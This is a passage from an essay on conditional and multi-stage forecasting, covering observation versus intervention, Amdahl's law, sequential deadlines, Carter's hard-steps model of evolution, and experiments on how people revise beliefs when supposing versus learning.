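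People seem able to reason in both ways when they know which one applies. In *Seeing Versus Doing*, Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) ran four experiments in which participants learned how a system worked only by observing it. The participants' predictions then differed depending on whether they believed an event had merely been observed or someone had brought it about. Forecasters who are asked only to "assume A" are not told which of these is true of A.

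### Luck, money and method

Even a forecaster who treats the condition as news should consider how the hurdle might have been cleared. Suppose a foundation has the same one-in-three chance of clearing A by itself in the fast and slow worlds. In the other two-thirds of cases, ordinary causes clear A half the time, so the foundation accounts for half of the worlds in which A is cleared. The probability of B is 50% if the foundation cleared A and 82% if ordinary causes did. A forecaster who knows only that A has been cleared should therefore say 66%, and should move to one of those two figures on learning how it was cleared.

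Ordinary causes also differ in what they imply about the remaining obstacles. Suppose a team of chemists has to make two difficult compounds and has just made the first. If they succeeded because a dirty flask happened to contain the right catalyst, their success is little evidence that they can make the second. If they had the money to hire 200 assistants and try every combination of ingredients, they will probably make the second too, provided that the search is no bigger and the money lasts. If they found a reaction that works on the whole family of compounds, the second is nearly finished already.

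A forecaster might give the second compound a 20% chance after a lucky accident, 50% after an expensive search and 90% after the discovery of a general method. If the three explanations seem equally likely given the success, the conditional probability is their average, 53%. The forecaster can reasonably use that number in a staged forecast, but will almost certainly need to change it a lot once the first compound exists and the chemists publish how they made it. That change wouldn't show that the earlier forecast was wrong.

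Some ways of meeting a prerequisite suggest that the next one is less likely to be met. If a government rescues only companies that would otherwise fail, then a company that survived its funding crisis through a rescue was probably weak. The money will help it, but a forecaster who counted the rescue as a sign of good management would be wrong, because it suggests the opposite.

The description of a success can hide the same problem. Imagine a software team that has dealt with three serious faults and now faces a fourth kind, which would destroy its customers' only copies of their records. The team has to prevent this fault, because fixing it afterwards wouldn't bring the records back. If the team repaired each earlier fault only after it had done its damage, "three problems solved" shows that the team can repair faults. It doesn't show that the team can see one coming, and if anything suggests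 that it can't.

Suppose, for example, that half of all teams are careful and prevent 80% of faults, while the other half are reactive and prevent 20%. Both kinds repair whatever they fail to prevent. Before seeing a team's record, a forecaster would give it a 50% chance of preventing the next fault. A careful team prevents none of three faults 0.8% of the time, and a reactive team 51% of the time. If a team has prevented none of its first three faults, the chance that it is careful is therefore under 2%, and its chance of preventing the fourth is 21%. If it has prevented all three, its chance of preventing the fourth is 79%. A forecaster who knows only that the team dealt with three faults, whether by prevention or repair, should stay at 50%, because both kinds of team always deal with their faults in one of these ways.

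Each of these calculations starts from three successes in a row. The formulas in the previous section justify an upward revision only if the later hurdle tests the same thing as the earlier ones. Repairing three faults is good evidence that the team will repair a fourth, but a forecaster would be wrong to count those repairs as successes at preventing faults.

### When the condition is a policy

The two readings are easy to confuse in the many forecasting questions that take a policy as their condition. In *Forecasting*, a post from May 2024, Molly Hickman, who was a data analyst at the Forecasting Research Institute, described questions that asked people to assume some policy would be in force by a certain year. Participants considered what the policy's adoption would imply about the world in that year. If the policy seemed very unlikely in the world they expected, they concluded that they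 were probably in a different one, such as, in her joking example, a world "where Russia has nuked the UK and there are dragons". She calls this reasoning understandable but doesn't say how many participants used it.

The definition of conditional probability also requires this. Hickman forecasts by imagining several kinds of world, estimating the chance of the outcome in each, and weighting each estimate by how likely that world is. Learning that a policy has passed changes the weights. She suspects that some people consider only the world they think most likely. Such a forecaster has no weights to change and can only add the policy to that world and see what follows. This is close to treating the policy as an intervention, perhaps unintentionally.

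The Institute could not read the answers as estimates of what the policy would do. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* (2026) shows how much such answers can differ from a policy's effect. FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasts, asked the AI model Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI-caused event doing more than $1 billion in damage. The answer was 62% assuming that the United States passed a legislative pause on training the most advanced AI systems before the end of 2026, and 8% assuming no pause. According to the model's written explanation, a pause had only a 1.5% chance of passing, and a hostile government would pass one in so short a time only after a severe shock. Such a shock would make both the legislation and the damage more likely, so the figures do not show that a pause itself would make a disaster about eight times as likely.

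The two figures are even compatible with a pause that lowers the chance of a disaster. If a pause could pass only in worlds where that chance would otherwise be 80%, and passing it cut that chance to 62%, a forecaster would report the same 62%.

Whether the forecaster has answered well depends on how the number is used. An insurer deciding how to set prices if news of a pause arrives should use the 62%, because the news would reveal the shock. So should anyone calculating the probability that a pause and a disaster both happen, which is 0.015 × 0.62, or about 0.9%. A senator deciding how to vote should ignore the comparison between 62% and 8%, because the vote would neither cause nor undo the shock.

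Prediction markets have the same difficulty when traders bet on what will happen if someone makes a certain decision. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight gives an example where the two readings lead to opposite forecasts. Suppose that replacing Elon Musk as head of Tesla would slightly raise the share price, but there are rumours that the chair of Tesla's board wants to ruin him. If she fired him, the rumours would probably be true, and she might go on to damage the company. Traders would rightly expect a lower price if Musk were fired, even though firing him would by itself raise it.

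The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed using such markets to guide decisions, considers this a smaller problem. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he traces it to information that may come out after traders set their prices and may then influence the decision. It follows from his account that the two readings coincide if the forecaster already knows everything that will move the decision-maker, because the decision then brings no news. They also coincide if the decision is made by lottery, which is why medical researchers assign treatments at random. Dynomight gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels of it are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking it reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all.

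Hanson's sequence implies that the size of the flaw depends on how much can come to light between the forecast and the decision. Very little may emerge if a board votes tomorrow and has already shared its papers. But when a policy might pass at any time in the next twenty years, most of what will decide whether it passes can emerge after the forecast. The Institute's questions are closer to the policy example because their conditions take the form "by a certain year", so its participants had good reason to infer a lot from them.

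An obvious fix is to tell forecasters to hold everything else equal. Hickman objects that they would then hardly be forecasting, because a world in which only the policy changes can't come about, and nobody could score a forecast about it. She is right if the instruction also holds the policy's consequences fixed. But an intervention, as Gebharter and colleagues define it, fixes only what came before the condition and what doesn't depend on it. The condition still has its effects, just as the alarm still empties the building. Forecasts about such interventions can be scored where a lottery decides who gets the treatment, as in a drug trial. A country can't pass a law in a random half of its possible futures, so for most policies her objection about scoring stands, however carefully the author words the question.

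## How a cleared hurdle changes the work and the time that remain

Clearing a hurdle often gives people something they can use on the next one, and it always takes time. Both effects change the odds of clearing later hurdles, apart from anything forecasters may learn from the success.

### Tools, money and motive

Suppose that, in the example of fast and slow progress, clearing A also provides a tool that raises the chance of clearing B from 10% to 30% if progress is slow and from 90% to 95% if it is fast. If someone intervenes to clear A in all 1,000 worlds, B is cleared in 475 of the fast worlds and 150 of the slow ones, so its probability rises from 50% to 62.5%. If a forecaster instead learns that A was cleared without intervention, 450 fast worlds and 50 slow ones remain, and the probability of B is 88.5%. That is only 6.5 points higher than it would have been without the tool, because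 most of the remaining worlds are fast ones, where B was already likely to be cleared. A forecaster who calculated the two revisions separately and added both to the original 50% would get 94.5%, which is too high.

Some of this help follows a fairly regular pattern called an experience curve, in which the cost of making something falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Technology Forecasting*, suggests asking what a fall of 5% per doubling would imply. Suppose a device costs $100 to make once 1,000 have been made. The first hurdle is to sell a million, and a later one is to get the cost below $65. Going from a thousand to a million takes about ten doublings, and 0.95 to the tenth power is 0.60, so the millionth device would cost about $60. A forecaster who judged the later hurdle by today's cost would count a problem that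 clearing the first hurdle would remove. At 2% per doubling, the cost would fall only to about $82, and the problem would remain.

Clearing one hurdle also changes how much people are willing to spend on the next. Suppose a project is worth $100 million if it clears both A and B, each of which has an even chance. Another $20 million of work on B would raise its chance to 80%. While A is undecided, that work is worth 0.5 × 0.3 × $100 million, or $15 million, which is less than it costs. Once A is cleared, the work is worth $30 million, and a sensible backer pays for it. The probability of B given A is therefore 80%, although a forecast based on the effort going into B today would put it at 50%. Late hurdles can look neglected because nobody has a reason to work on them yet.

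Opponents respond to success too, as Silver thought party leaders might in his "Endgame" stage.

The history of life has an example of one success supplying what a later one needed. Large animals need plenty of oxygen, which Earth's atmosphere lacked until about the last billion years. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, favours palaeobiologist William Schopf's explanation that photosynthesising bacteria produced the oxygen, but much of it combined with carbon again. After sexual reproduction appeared, evolution sped up and produced more varied organisms, whose buried remains kept more carbon away from the oxygen, so oxygen could build up.

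The same oxygen destroyed the conditions in which life had first arisen. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, call this "pulling up the ladder". A success can remove the conditions for its own repetition without harming the organisms that already exist. This matters to a forecaster when a later hurdle requires someone to repeat an earlier success. The first firm to win a market may make it harder for a second firm to enter, even though its success proved that customers exist.

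### Ways round a hurdle

A hurdle in a staged forecast usually describes one way of getting something done. Branwen argues that this makes forecasts of technology too pessimistic, because a technology needs only one working path. If a critic finds a fatal flaw in one component, engineers can try another component or a design that doesn't need one. For example, a critic would have been right to say that the Wright brothers' machine would never fly like a bird, but people could fly without imitating birds.

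His example of virtual reality shows how a requirement can shrink. The eye sees fine detail only where it is pointing, so a graphics chip can draw that part of the picture sharply and the rest roughly. This can make a headset possible even if chips can't draw the whole picture sharply for each eye fast enough. Clearing the earlier hurdles makes such solutions more likely, since a company with a million customers can pay many more engineers to look for them than a company with a prototype can.

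Counting every route to a goal can raise a forecast substantially. If five independent routes each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that all five fail is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%. The goal therefore has a 67% chance of being reached, while a forecaster who considered only one route would have said 20%.

Shared causes reduce this advantage. Suppose each route has a 38% chance of working if the problem is manageable and a 2% chance if it isn't, and the two cases are equally likely. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 91% in the first case and 10% in the second, which averages 50%. If the routes all succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works is 20%. Shared causes therefore raise the chance of clearing several compulsory hurdles in a row but lower the chance that at least one of several alternatives will work,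 so a forecaster who assumes independence will be too pessimistic about the first and too optimistic about the second.

Branwen cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme. Both had, in his words, "money no object" and pursued several routes at once. Every route was formidably difficult, but at least one worked. A small company that can afford only one attempt at a time could try the same routes, but it may run out of money or time before it reaches one that works.

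He makes two exceptions. The first is a physical limit on the goal itself, since ingenuity can't achieve what thermodynamics or information theory rules out. For cryonics, proof that the brain loses all the relevant information within minutes or hours of death would settle the matter. He doesn't think a chain of guesses would settle it, and he mocks a calculation that gives 10% each to dying in a hospital, being preserved within hours, the cryonics company surviving and the body being regrown. People can die elsewhere, for instance, and patients don't necessarily thaw if the company goes bankrupt.

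Accepting that objection changes the numbers in the chain but doesn't make their product high. Four stages at 10% each give a 0.01% chance of clearing all four. If allowing for alternatives tripled every figure, the product would still be only 0.8%.

The second exception is a step with no substitute. Branwen compares two ways of producing a human genome with many chosen traits. Iterated embryo selection would breed many generations in the laboratory by repeatedly turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back. He thinks there is probably only one effective procedure for this, so the method fails if that procedure fails. Genome synthesis would assemble the DNA from scratch, and chemists have many ways of joining its units. He expected synthesis to arrive first, although embryo selection had a considerable head start.

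His general claim that "few steps are truly required" rests mostly on technologies that succeeded. Edison persisted and found a material that worked for his light bulb, but inventors who tried hundreds of materials and found nothing are harder to name. The essay also treats an error of 20 years as minor "in the grand scheme of things". That may be fair for a forecast of whether something will ever happen, but when a forecast has a date, taking 20 years to find a way round a hurdle may amount to failing to clear it.

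### How removing one obstacle exposes another

If a project takes 100 months, 90 for design and 10 for testing, a new tool that makes design ten times as fast cuts design to 9 months and the whole project to 19. Testing still takes 10 months and is no harder than before, but it has become the bottleneck, rising from 10% of the total time to 53%.

The general rule is Amdahl's law. In the form that Saylor Academy gives, if a share p of the original time becomes s times as fast, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

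1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For the project, p is 0.9 and s is 10, so the factor is 1 / (0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3. Even if design took no time, testing would still take ten months, so the project could be at most ten times as fast.

The rule is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. Amdahl (1967) disputed the idea that joining many processors together was the way to make computers faster. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, and these seemed to have to run one after another. He thought designers might halve that share in a special-purpose machine, but would almost certainly not cut it to a third. The machine could therefore become only five to seven times as fast, however many processors shared the remaining work.

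Errors in the testing estimate matter more now that testing takes up more of the schedule, though this is no reason to think testing more likely to fail. If the deadline is 24 months, the project had no chance of meeting it before the new tool and now has five months to spare. A ten-month overrun in testing, which would have lengthened the original project by 10%, now lengthens it by more than half and misses the deadline. Testing also becomes a slightly better target than design for the next improvement. Before the tool, doubling the speed of design would have saved 45 months, compared with 5 for testing. With the tool, doubling the speed of design saves only 4.5 months, while the saving for testing is still 5.

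Amdahl also saw why the remaining obstacles tend to look insoluble. It is hard to foresee how designers will get past bottlenecks, he wrote, because "if it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." People usually deal first with the problems they know how to solve, so the remaining ones are harder than average. But he added that designers had overcome each obstacle in turn. The lack of a solution to a late hurdle today is partly a sign of difficulty and partly what one would expect of any unsolved problem.

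Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same size. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results from Sandia National Laboratories that seemed to break it. On a machine with 1,024 processors, three scientific programs ran between 1,016 and 1,021 times as fast as they would have on one processor. The parts that had to run in sequence took 0.4% to 0.8% of the time on one processor, so the law allows a speedup of only about 110 to 200 times. The explanation is that scientists with a faster machine solve a bigger problem, with a finer grid or more steps, in about the same time. The parallel work grew with the number of processors, while the sequential work, such as loading the program, hardly grew.

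The project's designers could likewise spend their 90 months on something ten times as elaborate. If testing it still takes ten months, testing stays at 10% of the total and no new bottleneck appears. The larger project would have taken 910 months by the old methods, so the work now goes 9.1 times as fast. But if a design ten times as elaborate needs ten times as much testing, the total is 190 months instead of 1,000, and the speedup is back to 5.3 times. Juurlink and Meenderinck, in *Amdahl's Law for Predicting the Future of Multicores Considered Harmful*, object to computer-chip forecasts that hold the size of the problem fixed, but it is also a mistake to assume that the slow part never grows.

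The slow part's share of the work also depends on when it is measured. Testing takes 10% of the project before the improvement and 53% after it. Putting the 53% into Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1.7, although the true speedup is 5.3. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* argues that this kind of confusion explains the apparent conflict between the two laws. A forecaster who asks an expert what share of the work is hard to speed up should therefore find out whether the expert means the share now or the share after everything else has become faster.

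### Two steps and one deadline

Testing can't start until there is something to test, so months spent on design leave less time for testing. When the length of each step is uncertain, this can lower the probability of finishing a later step in time by a surprising amount.

Take two steps that have to happen in order within 20 years. Each has an exponential waiting time with a mean of 20 years, which means that the chance of finishing in the next month is always the same, however long people have already been working. The chance of still waiting after t years is then e^(−t/20), where e is about 2.718. If work on the second step started now, the chance of finishing it within the 20 years would be

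1 − e^(−20/20) = 1 − 1/e = 63%

Now suppose a forecaster knows only that the first step was finished at some point within the 20 years. To get the chance of the second, it is easiest to count time in units of 20 years, so that the whole window has length 1. If the first step finishes at time t, the second has 1 − t left. Adding up over every possible t gives the chance that both finish:

P(both) = ∫₀¹ e^(−t) × (1 − e^(−(1−t))) dt = ∫₀¹ (e^(−t) − 1/e) dt = 1 − 2/e = 26%

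Dividing this by the 63% chance that the first step finishes in time gives a 42% chance that the second then does too. The second step is no harder than before, but it has less time. When the first step finishes in time, it takes 8.4 years on average, which leaves only 11.6 years for the second.

A forecaster who multiplied the two stand-alone probabilities would get 0.63 × 0.63, or 40%, when the true figure is 26%. This error makes the forecast too high, the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, and it grows quickly with the number of steps. For six such steps, multiplying gives 6.4%, but the chance of finishing all six in order within 20 years is 0.06%. The 6.4% would be right if all six steps could begin today and run side by side. Before multiplying, a forecaster therefore has to check which steps must wait for others.

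When the first step succeeds matters as much as whether it does. The second step has a 59% chance of finishing in time if the first takes 2 years, but only 22% if the first takes 15. A forecaster asked to "assume A has been achieved by the deadline" has to average over all the possible completion dates, but can easily picture A as already achieved today and answer 63%.

Clearing the first step can speed up the second enough to make up for the lost time. If it cuts the expected wait for the second step from 20 years to 10, the chance of clearing the second, given the first, is again exactly 63%.

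Finishing the first step uses up time, but it is also evidence that progress is fast, and that evidence can outweigh the lost time. Suppose that, instead of having a known mean of 20 years, the steps take 5 years each on average if progress is fast and 50 years each if it is slow, and that the two are equally likely. Either step, if started now, would have a 66% chance of being finished within 20 years. If we assume that the first is finished at some point in those 20 years, the second has a 74% chance of being finished by the end of them, because a field that completed one step in time is probably a fast one. The same assumption that lowered the probability by 21 points when the pace was known therefore raises it by 8 points here.

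### Very unlikely steps that all succeed

The effect of a deadline is most striking when every step would normally take far longer than the time available. The physicist Brandon Carter calls a step "hard" if it would eventually happen given unlimited time but is improbable within the time that exists. If n hard steps are all completed in order within a time T, each took about T/(n + 1) on average, however hard it was. Carter worked out this result in 1983 while thinking about the evolution of intelligent life, and Robin Hanson later gave a simple illustration of it.

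This follows from the exponential waiting time. A step with a mean wait of 1,000 years has a 2% chance of happening in the next 20. That chance is spread almost evenly over the 20 years, at about a tenth of a percentage point a year, because the step is very unlikely to have happened already. For a step with a mean wait of a million years, the chance is a thousand times smaller each year but also spread almost evenly. So if either step happens within the 20 years, it is about equally likely to happen at any point in them, and on average it happens halfway through.

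With several hard steps, the probability of any particular set of durations is roughly the product of these flat yearly chances. The product is the same for every set that fits inside the window, so all ways of dividing the window are equally likely. The n steps and the time left over at the end divide the window into n + 1 parts. These parts are interchangeable, so each averages T/(n + 1). Feoli and Rampone reach the same answer from the finishing time in *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* The chance that all n steps are complete by time t, given that they are complete by T, is (t/T)ⁿ. The average finishing time is then nT/(n + 1), which leaves T/(n + 1) at the end.

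Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, imagines having an hour to open five combination locks in sequence by trial and error. The first lock has one dial of ten numbers, the second has two dials, and so on up to five. In the rare hours when all five locks open, the average times are as follows.

| Lock | Usual average time | Average when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
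| Two dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Three dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| Four dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| Five dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left over | – | 14 minutes |

When someone succeeds, the easy locks take about their usual time. The last two take the same time as each other, though one normally takes ten times as long. Their difficulty affects how often anyone succeeds, which happens in only about one hour in 10,000, but not how long the locks take when someone does.

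The result assumes success at every step, including the last. A staged forecast assumes success only at the earlier steps, so the last can still fail. Someone who has opened four locks and has half an hour left has a 0.5% chance of opening the fifth in time. The table's figure of 14 minutes covers only the people who did open the fifth lock, and would badly mislead anyone who used it as a forecast. A history of successful inventions can mislead in the same way. Every obstacle it describes was overcome in a reasonable time, because it leaves out the inventions whose obstacles weren't.

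When a forecaster assumes only that the earlier steps succeeded, each hard step of known difficulty is less likely than the one before. If each step takes 1,000 years on average and the window is 20 years, the first step has a 2% chance. The second has a 1% chance given the first, the third 0.67% given the first two, and the sixth 0.33% given the first five. Each success uses up time and, because the difficulty is already known, gives the forecaster no new information, so it lowers the probability of the next success instead of raising it as under Laplace's rule.

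The total chance also depends heavily on the deadline. According to Overcoming Bias' *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*, the chance of completing n hard steps by time t grows as tⁿ. With five hard steps, a forecaster who misjudges the available time by a factor of two can therefore misjudge the chance of success by a factor of 32.

### The dispute over evolution

Carter could assume that every step had succeeded because people exist. Observers find themselves only on planets where every step succeeded, however rare those planets are. If some steps on the way to intelligent life were hard, the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable should be about as long as the average gap between them. Carter first expected Earth to stay habitable for about another 5 billion years, roughly its present age, which implied only one or two hard steps. Later climate studies reduced that estimate to about 1 billion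 years, and Carter raised the number of hard steps to five or six. His candidates include the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, large animals and human intelligence.

Under the model, life's early appearance on Earth also does not mean that life must start easily. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, points out that the origin of life could have been one of the hard steps and still have come early, because on planets that produce observers a hard step may take much less time than it normally would.

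Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. On their account, Earth's surface was at first unfit for complex cells, animals and humans, and each appeared fairly soon after the environment allowed it. Humans came late because changes such as the build-up of oxygen take billions of years. The order of events is the same as in Carter's model, but they attribute the delay to waiting for suitable conditions instead of to many failed attempts.

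Much of the case for hard steps rests on each candidate seeming to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations. The first organisms to complete a step may have taken the space and food that others would have needed to follow. Or the step may have happened several times, but all but one of the lineages died out. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had turned a captured bacterium into a permanent photosynthesising part only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done much the same within the last 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species are known. If the lineage had lived a billion years ago and died out, biologists probably wouldn't know that the step had happened twice.

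The paper offers a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but doesn't claim to have disproved it. Hanson's reply, Overcoming Bias' *Life Without Hard Steps?*, grants that any one of the known steps could have been delayed until conditions were right. He distinguishes four kinds of step: a change in the surroundings that makes progress possible, a process of roughly fixed length, a search that can go on until it succeeds, and a single chance that is either taken or lost for good. Only the search behaves like a lock. If a history contains some of the other kinds, one subtracts the time they took and applies Carter's formula to the rest. The same categories apply to ordinary forecasts, where a two-year safety trial has a fixed length, a hunt for a catalyst is a search, and a referendum may be a single chance.

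Hanson's main complaint is that the critics don't explain why the great changes in the history of life are roughly evenly spaced, or why that spacing is close to the time Earth has left. Without hard steps, he sees no explanation except coincidence. He also thinks that if intelligent life were as likely as the critics suggest, it would still take some very improbable event to explain why nobody has seen signs of it elsewhere.

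The even spacing is weaker evidence than it seems. Mills and colleagues put the average gap between five popular candidates at 0.84 billion years, with the shortest about 0.5 billion and the longest at most 1.4 billion. Hard steps should produce much less regular gaps. Among five gaps with that mean, the longest would average 1.9 billion years and the shortest 0.17 billion. The actual gaps may be more even because of how researchers chose the candidates. Mills and colleagues note that Hanson and the Earth scientist Andrew Watson had proposed rough evenness as one criterion for recognising a hard step, and a pattern used to select the steps can't also confirm the model. The match with the time remaining is harder to dismiss, but it is only one data point, and the estimates of the time remaining that Mills and colleagues cite range from 1 billion to 1.9 billion years.

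Both models also assume that a completed step stays completed. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends Carter's model to include catastrophes that can undo a completed step. A constant risk of setbacks makes the whole sequence less likely to finish, but the sequences that do finish tend to have passed quickly through their vulnerable stages. An observer looking back from a success would see rapid progress and could easily conclude that the danger had been small.

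Astronomers may eventually be able to tell which explanation is right. In the published version of their paper, which Hanson quotes, Mills and colleagues predict that if they are right, many sufficiently old Earth-like planets will have atmospheres like Earth's in its later eras, and signs of technology will be common among them. If the steps were hard, nearly all such planets should have stopped at an earlier stage.

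## Experiments on supposing, learning and combining probabilities

Psychologists have tested whether people revise the odds on a later obstacle as much as they should according to the calculations above. The simplest test compares people who learn that a condition is true with people who only suppose it is. If both groups treat the condition as new information, they should give the same answers.

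### Cards and swing states

*Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) reports three such experiments with students at Princeton University. In the first, 40 students saw five decks of 20 cards. Each card had a green or yellow square on its upper half and a dog or a duck on its lower half. The experimenter showed each card for about half a second, too briefly for counting, and the student shuffled the deck and drew one card face down. For half the students, the experimenter uncovered part of the card, for example a green square, and asked for the probability that the hidden part was a dog. The other students saw no part of their card and gave the probability of a dog supposing that the square was green. Each of these students was paired with one in the first group and answered the same questions.

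The students who learned part of the card missed the correct probability by 0.09 on average, and those who only supposed it missed by 0.16. The learner was more accurate in 16 of the 20 pairs. The second experiment used another 40 students and decks in which colour and animal were more closely linked. One deck had nine green dogs, two green ducks, one yellow dog and eight yellow ducks. Learners missed by 0.13 on average and supposers by 0.21, and the learner was again more accurate in 16 of the 20 pairs.

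In the first experiment, the supposers gave more extreme answers than the learners, and in the second they gave less extreme ones, so these results don't mean that people who suppose always revise too little. The contents of the decks help explain the switch, because they determined how far from 0.5 the correct answers were on average.

| Average distance from 0.5 | First experiment | Second experiment |
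|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| After learning | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| When supposing | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The condition was much more informative in the second experiment than in the first. The learners' answers reflected part of that difference, but the supposers were about as confident in both experiments. In the first, the supposers would have done better by answering 0.5 every time, which would have given an average error of 0.13. In the second, they did better than that strategy, which would have given an average error of 0.30, so they had taken in something about the decks.

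The third experiment was closer to a real forecast. It asked 60 students, in three groups of 20, about Bill Clinton's results in pairs of swing states in the 1992 presidential election. The learners watched the experimenter look up the first state's result on a website, then gave the probability that Clinton had the same result, win or loss, in the second state. The supposers answered the same questions but were only asked to suppose the first result. A control group judged the second state without learning or supposing the first result.

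Clinton's national popularity affected every state, so a win in one should make a win in another more likely. Estimates averaged 0.51 in the control group, 0.64 among the learners and 0.53 among the supposers. The supposers' average was not significantly different from the control group's. Clinton had won both states or lost both in 60% of the pairs, so the learners' estimates were about right on average and the supposers' were too low.

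Zhao and colleagues scored accuracy by squaring the difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event had happened and 0 if it hadn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The learners scored 0.18, the supposers 0.25 and the control group 0.29. The learners also distinguished better between pairs of states that had gone the same way and pairs that hadn't, giving them average probabilities of 0.72 and 0.50, compared with 0.55 and 0.48 for the supposers.

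Zhao and colleagues suggest that the supposers suffered from "a deficit of imagination" and couldn't simulate really believing the condition. They ask readers to suppose that lions have been found roaming their neighbourhood. Few people could say in advance what probabilities they would then give to other events. Zhao and colleagues compare this to people's difficulty in predicting their own future feelings.

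The swing-state results could have other explanations. The learners saw a real result in each of five rounds, so by the last round they knew how Clinton had done in five states, while the supposers knew none of his results. Some of the learners' advantage may have come from the earlier rounds. The experimenter also told the supposers that each round was a "winning" or "losing" one, apparently at random. A student who thought of the win as imposed by the game, like the interventions discussed earlier, would have had no reason to revise and so would have answered about 0.51. Neither explanation works well for the card experiment, where every deck was new and the condition described a card that the student had just drawn.

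The samples were also small, and the finding that supposing had almost no effect rests on 20 people. The gap between supposers and controls was 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8, so students in general might revise by as much as 10 points when supposing, compared with the 13 points that learning produced. Each person also supposed only one thing at a time, whereas someone judging the sixth stage of a staged forecast has to suppose five things at once.

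### A larger test with coloured balls

In the closest later test, a working paper called *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) registered their plan in advance and analysed answers from 450 people online. A computer picked one of two bags at random and drew a ball from it. Participants knew how many blue and orange balls each bag held, and gave the probability that the computer had picked each bag. One group answered after seeing the ball. A second group answered before seeing it, assuming it was one particular colour. A third group also answered before seeing it, but gave one answer for each colour.

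People who had seen the ball missed the correct probability by 7.2 percentage points on average, and those who had assumed its colour missed by about 11. Both groups revised too little. Aina and colleagues measured this with an exponent on the factor by which the evidence should multiply the odds. An exponent of 1 is the correct revision. With an exponent of 0.5, a person who should multiply the odds by 4 multiplies them by the square root of 4, which is 2. The exponent was 0.76 for people who had seen the ball and 0.63 for those who had assumed its colour, so the second group revised less.

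If one bag is 85% blue and the other is 15% blue, drawing a blue ball should raise the probability of the first bag from 50% to 85%. The exponent of 0.76, for people who have seen the evidence, raises it to 79%, and the exponent of 0.63, for people who only suppose it, raises it to 75%. Most of the shortfall is therefore present even when people have seen the evidence. Supposing adds about four points, a much smaller effect than in the swing-state experiment. The shortfall after seeing evidence also fits Silver's slowness to revise after successes he had seen.

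Practice didn't help the people who assumed one colour, whose average error grew by 0.4 points a round over ten rounds. Thinking about both colours helped when the bags were mirror images, such as 85% and 15% blue, and the third group then did about as well as people who had seen the ball. It didn't help when the bags were lopsided, such as 95% and 30% blue, because people treated the two colours as equally informative. Most hurdles resemble the lopsided bags. For example, failing at an easy hurdle is much stronger evidence about a venture than clearing it.

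Before collecting the data, Aina and colleagues asked 38 academic economists whether considering both colours in advance would change people's accuracy. Most expected no difference, 37% expected an improvement, and only one expected the drop in accuracy that the experiment found.

The study used only fairly strong evidence, because earlier experiments had found that people often overreact to weak evidence. It can't show whether people revise too little when they suppose something barely informative. The first card experiment, where colour and animal were loosely linked, suggests that they may revise too much in such cases. The groups were also paid differently, because people who assumed a colour that the computer didn't draw received a fixed £1 whatever they answered. Aina and colleagues found no sign that this made them less attentive.

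Strößner and Hahn (2024), in *Learning from conditional probabilities*, studied the related question of how people revise their beliefs when somebody tells them a new conditional probability. This differs from asking people to work out a conditional probability by supposing that the condition holds, so it doesn't test the earlier finding.

### Hindsight bias and its possible reverse

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more probable after learning that it happened. Yudkowsky guesses that a "reverse hindsight bias" makes people revise their forecasts too little for successes they only imagine. This would be a matching error made before the event.

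An experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff in 1977 comes close to testing this. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes how people read the design of a scientific study, then either learned its result or considered the same result hypothetically. Those who had learned the result found it less surprising and thought a repeat of the study was more likely to produce it again. The second judgment resembles a staged forecast, because people are estimating how likely another success is after the first. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports a repeat of the experiment. *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists this repeat as successful, with 608 participants and a difference of 0.40 standard deviations between the groups.

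Munnich and colleagues found little sign of the effect in two experiments with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. Each experiment compared the perceived chance of a successful repeat for each of four studies, and only one of the eight comparisons showed a significant difference. They had asked all participants to explain how the opposite result could have come about, and suggest that this may have removed the bias. But Slovic and Fischhoff found that asking people who knew the result to explain the opposite one only weakened the effect. The record for judgments about past events is also mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 experiment.

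Even where learning has a larger effect than supposing, the learners may be wrong. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Somebody has drawn two red and two blue, so the chance that the fifth is blue is 50%. If the fifth turns out to be blue, the chance that the next ball is blue should rise to 57% by Laplace's rule. Fischhoff and Beyth accept that kind of increase, but they believed that in real life people often just make the outcome seem less surprising than it was, as if they "knew it all along". If so, learners revise too much, and a person who revises less when supposing may be closer to the truth.

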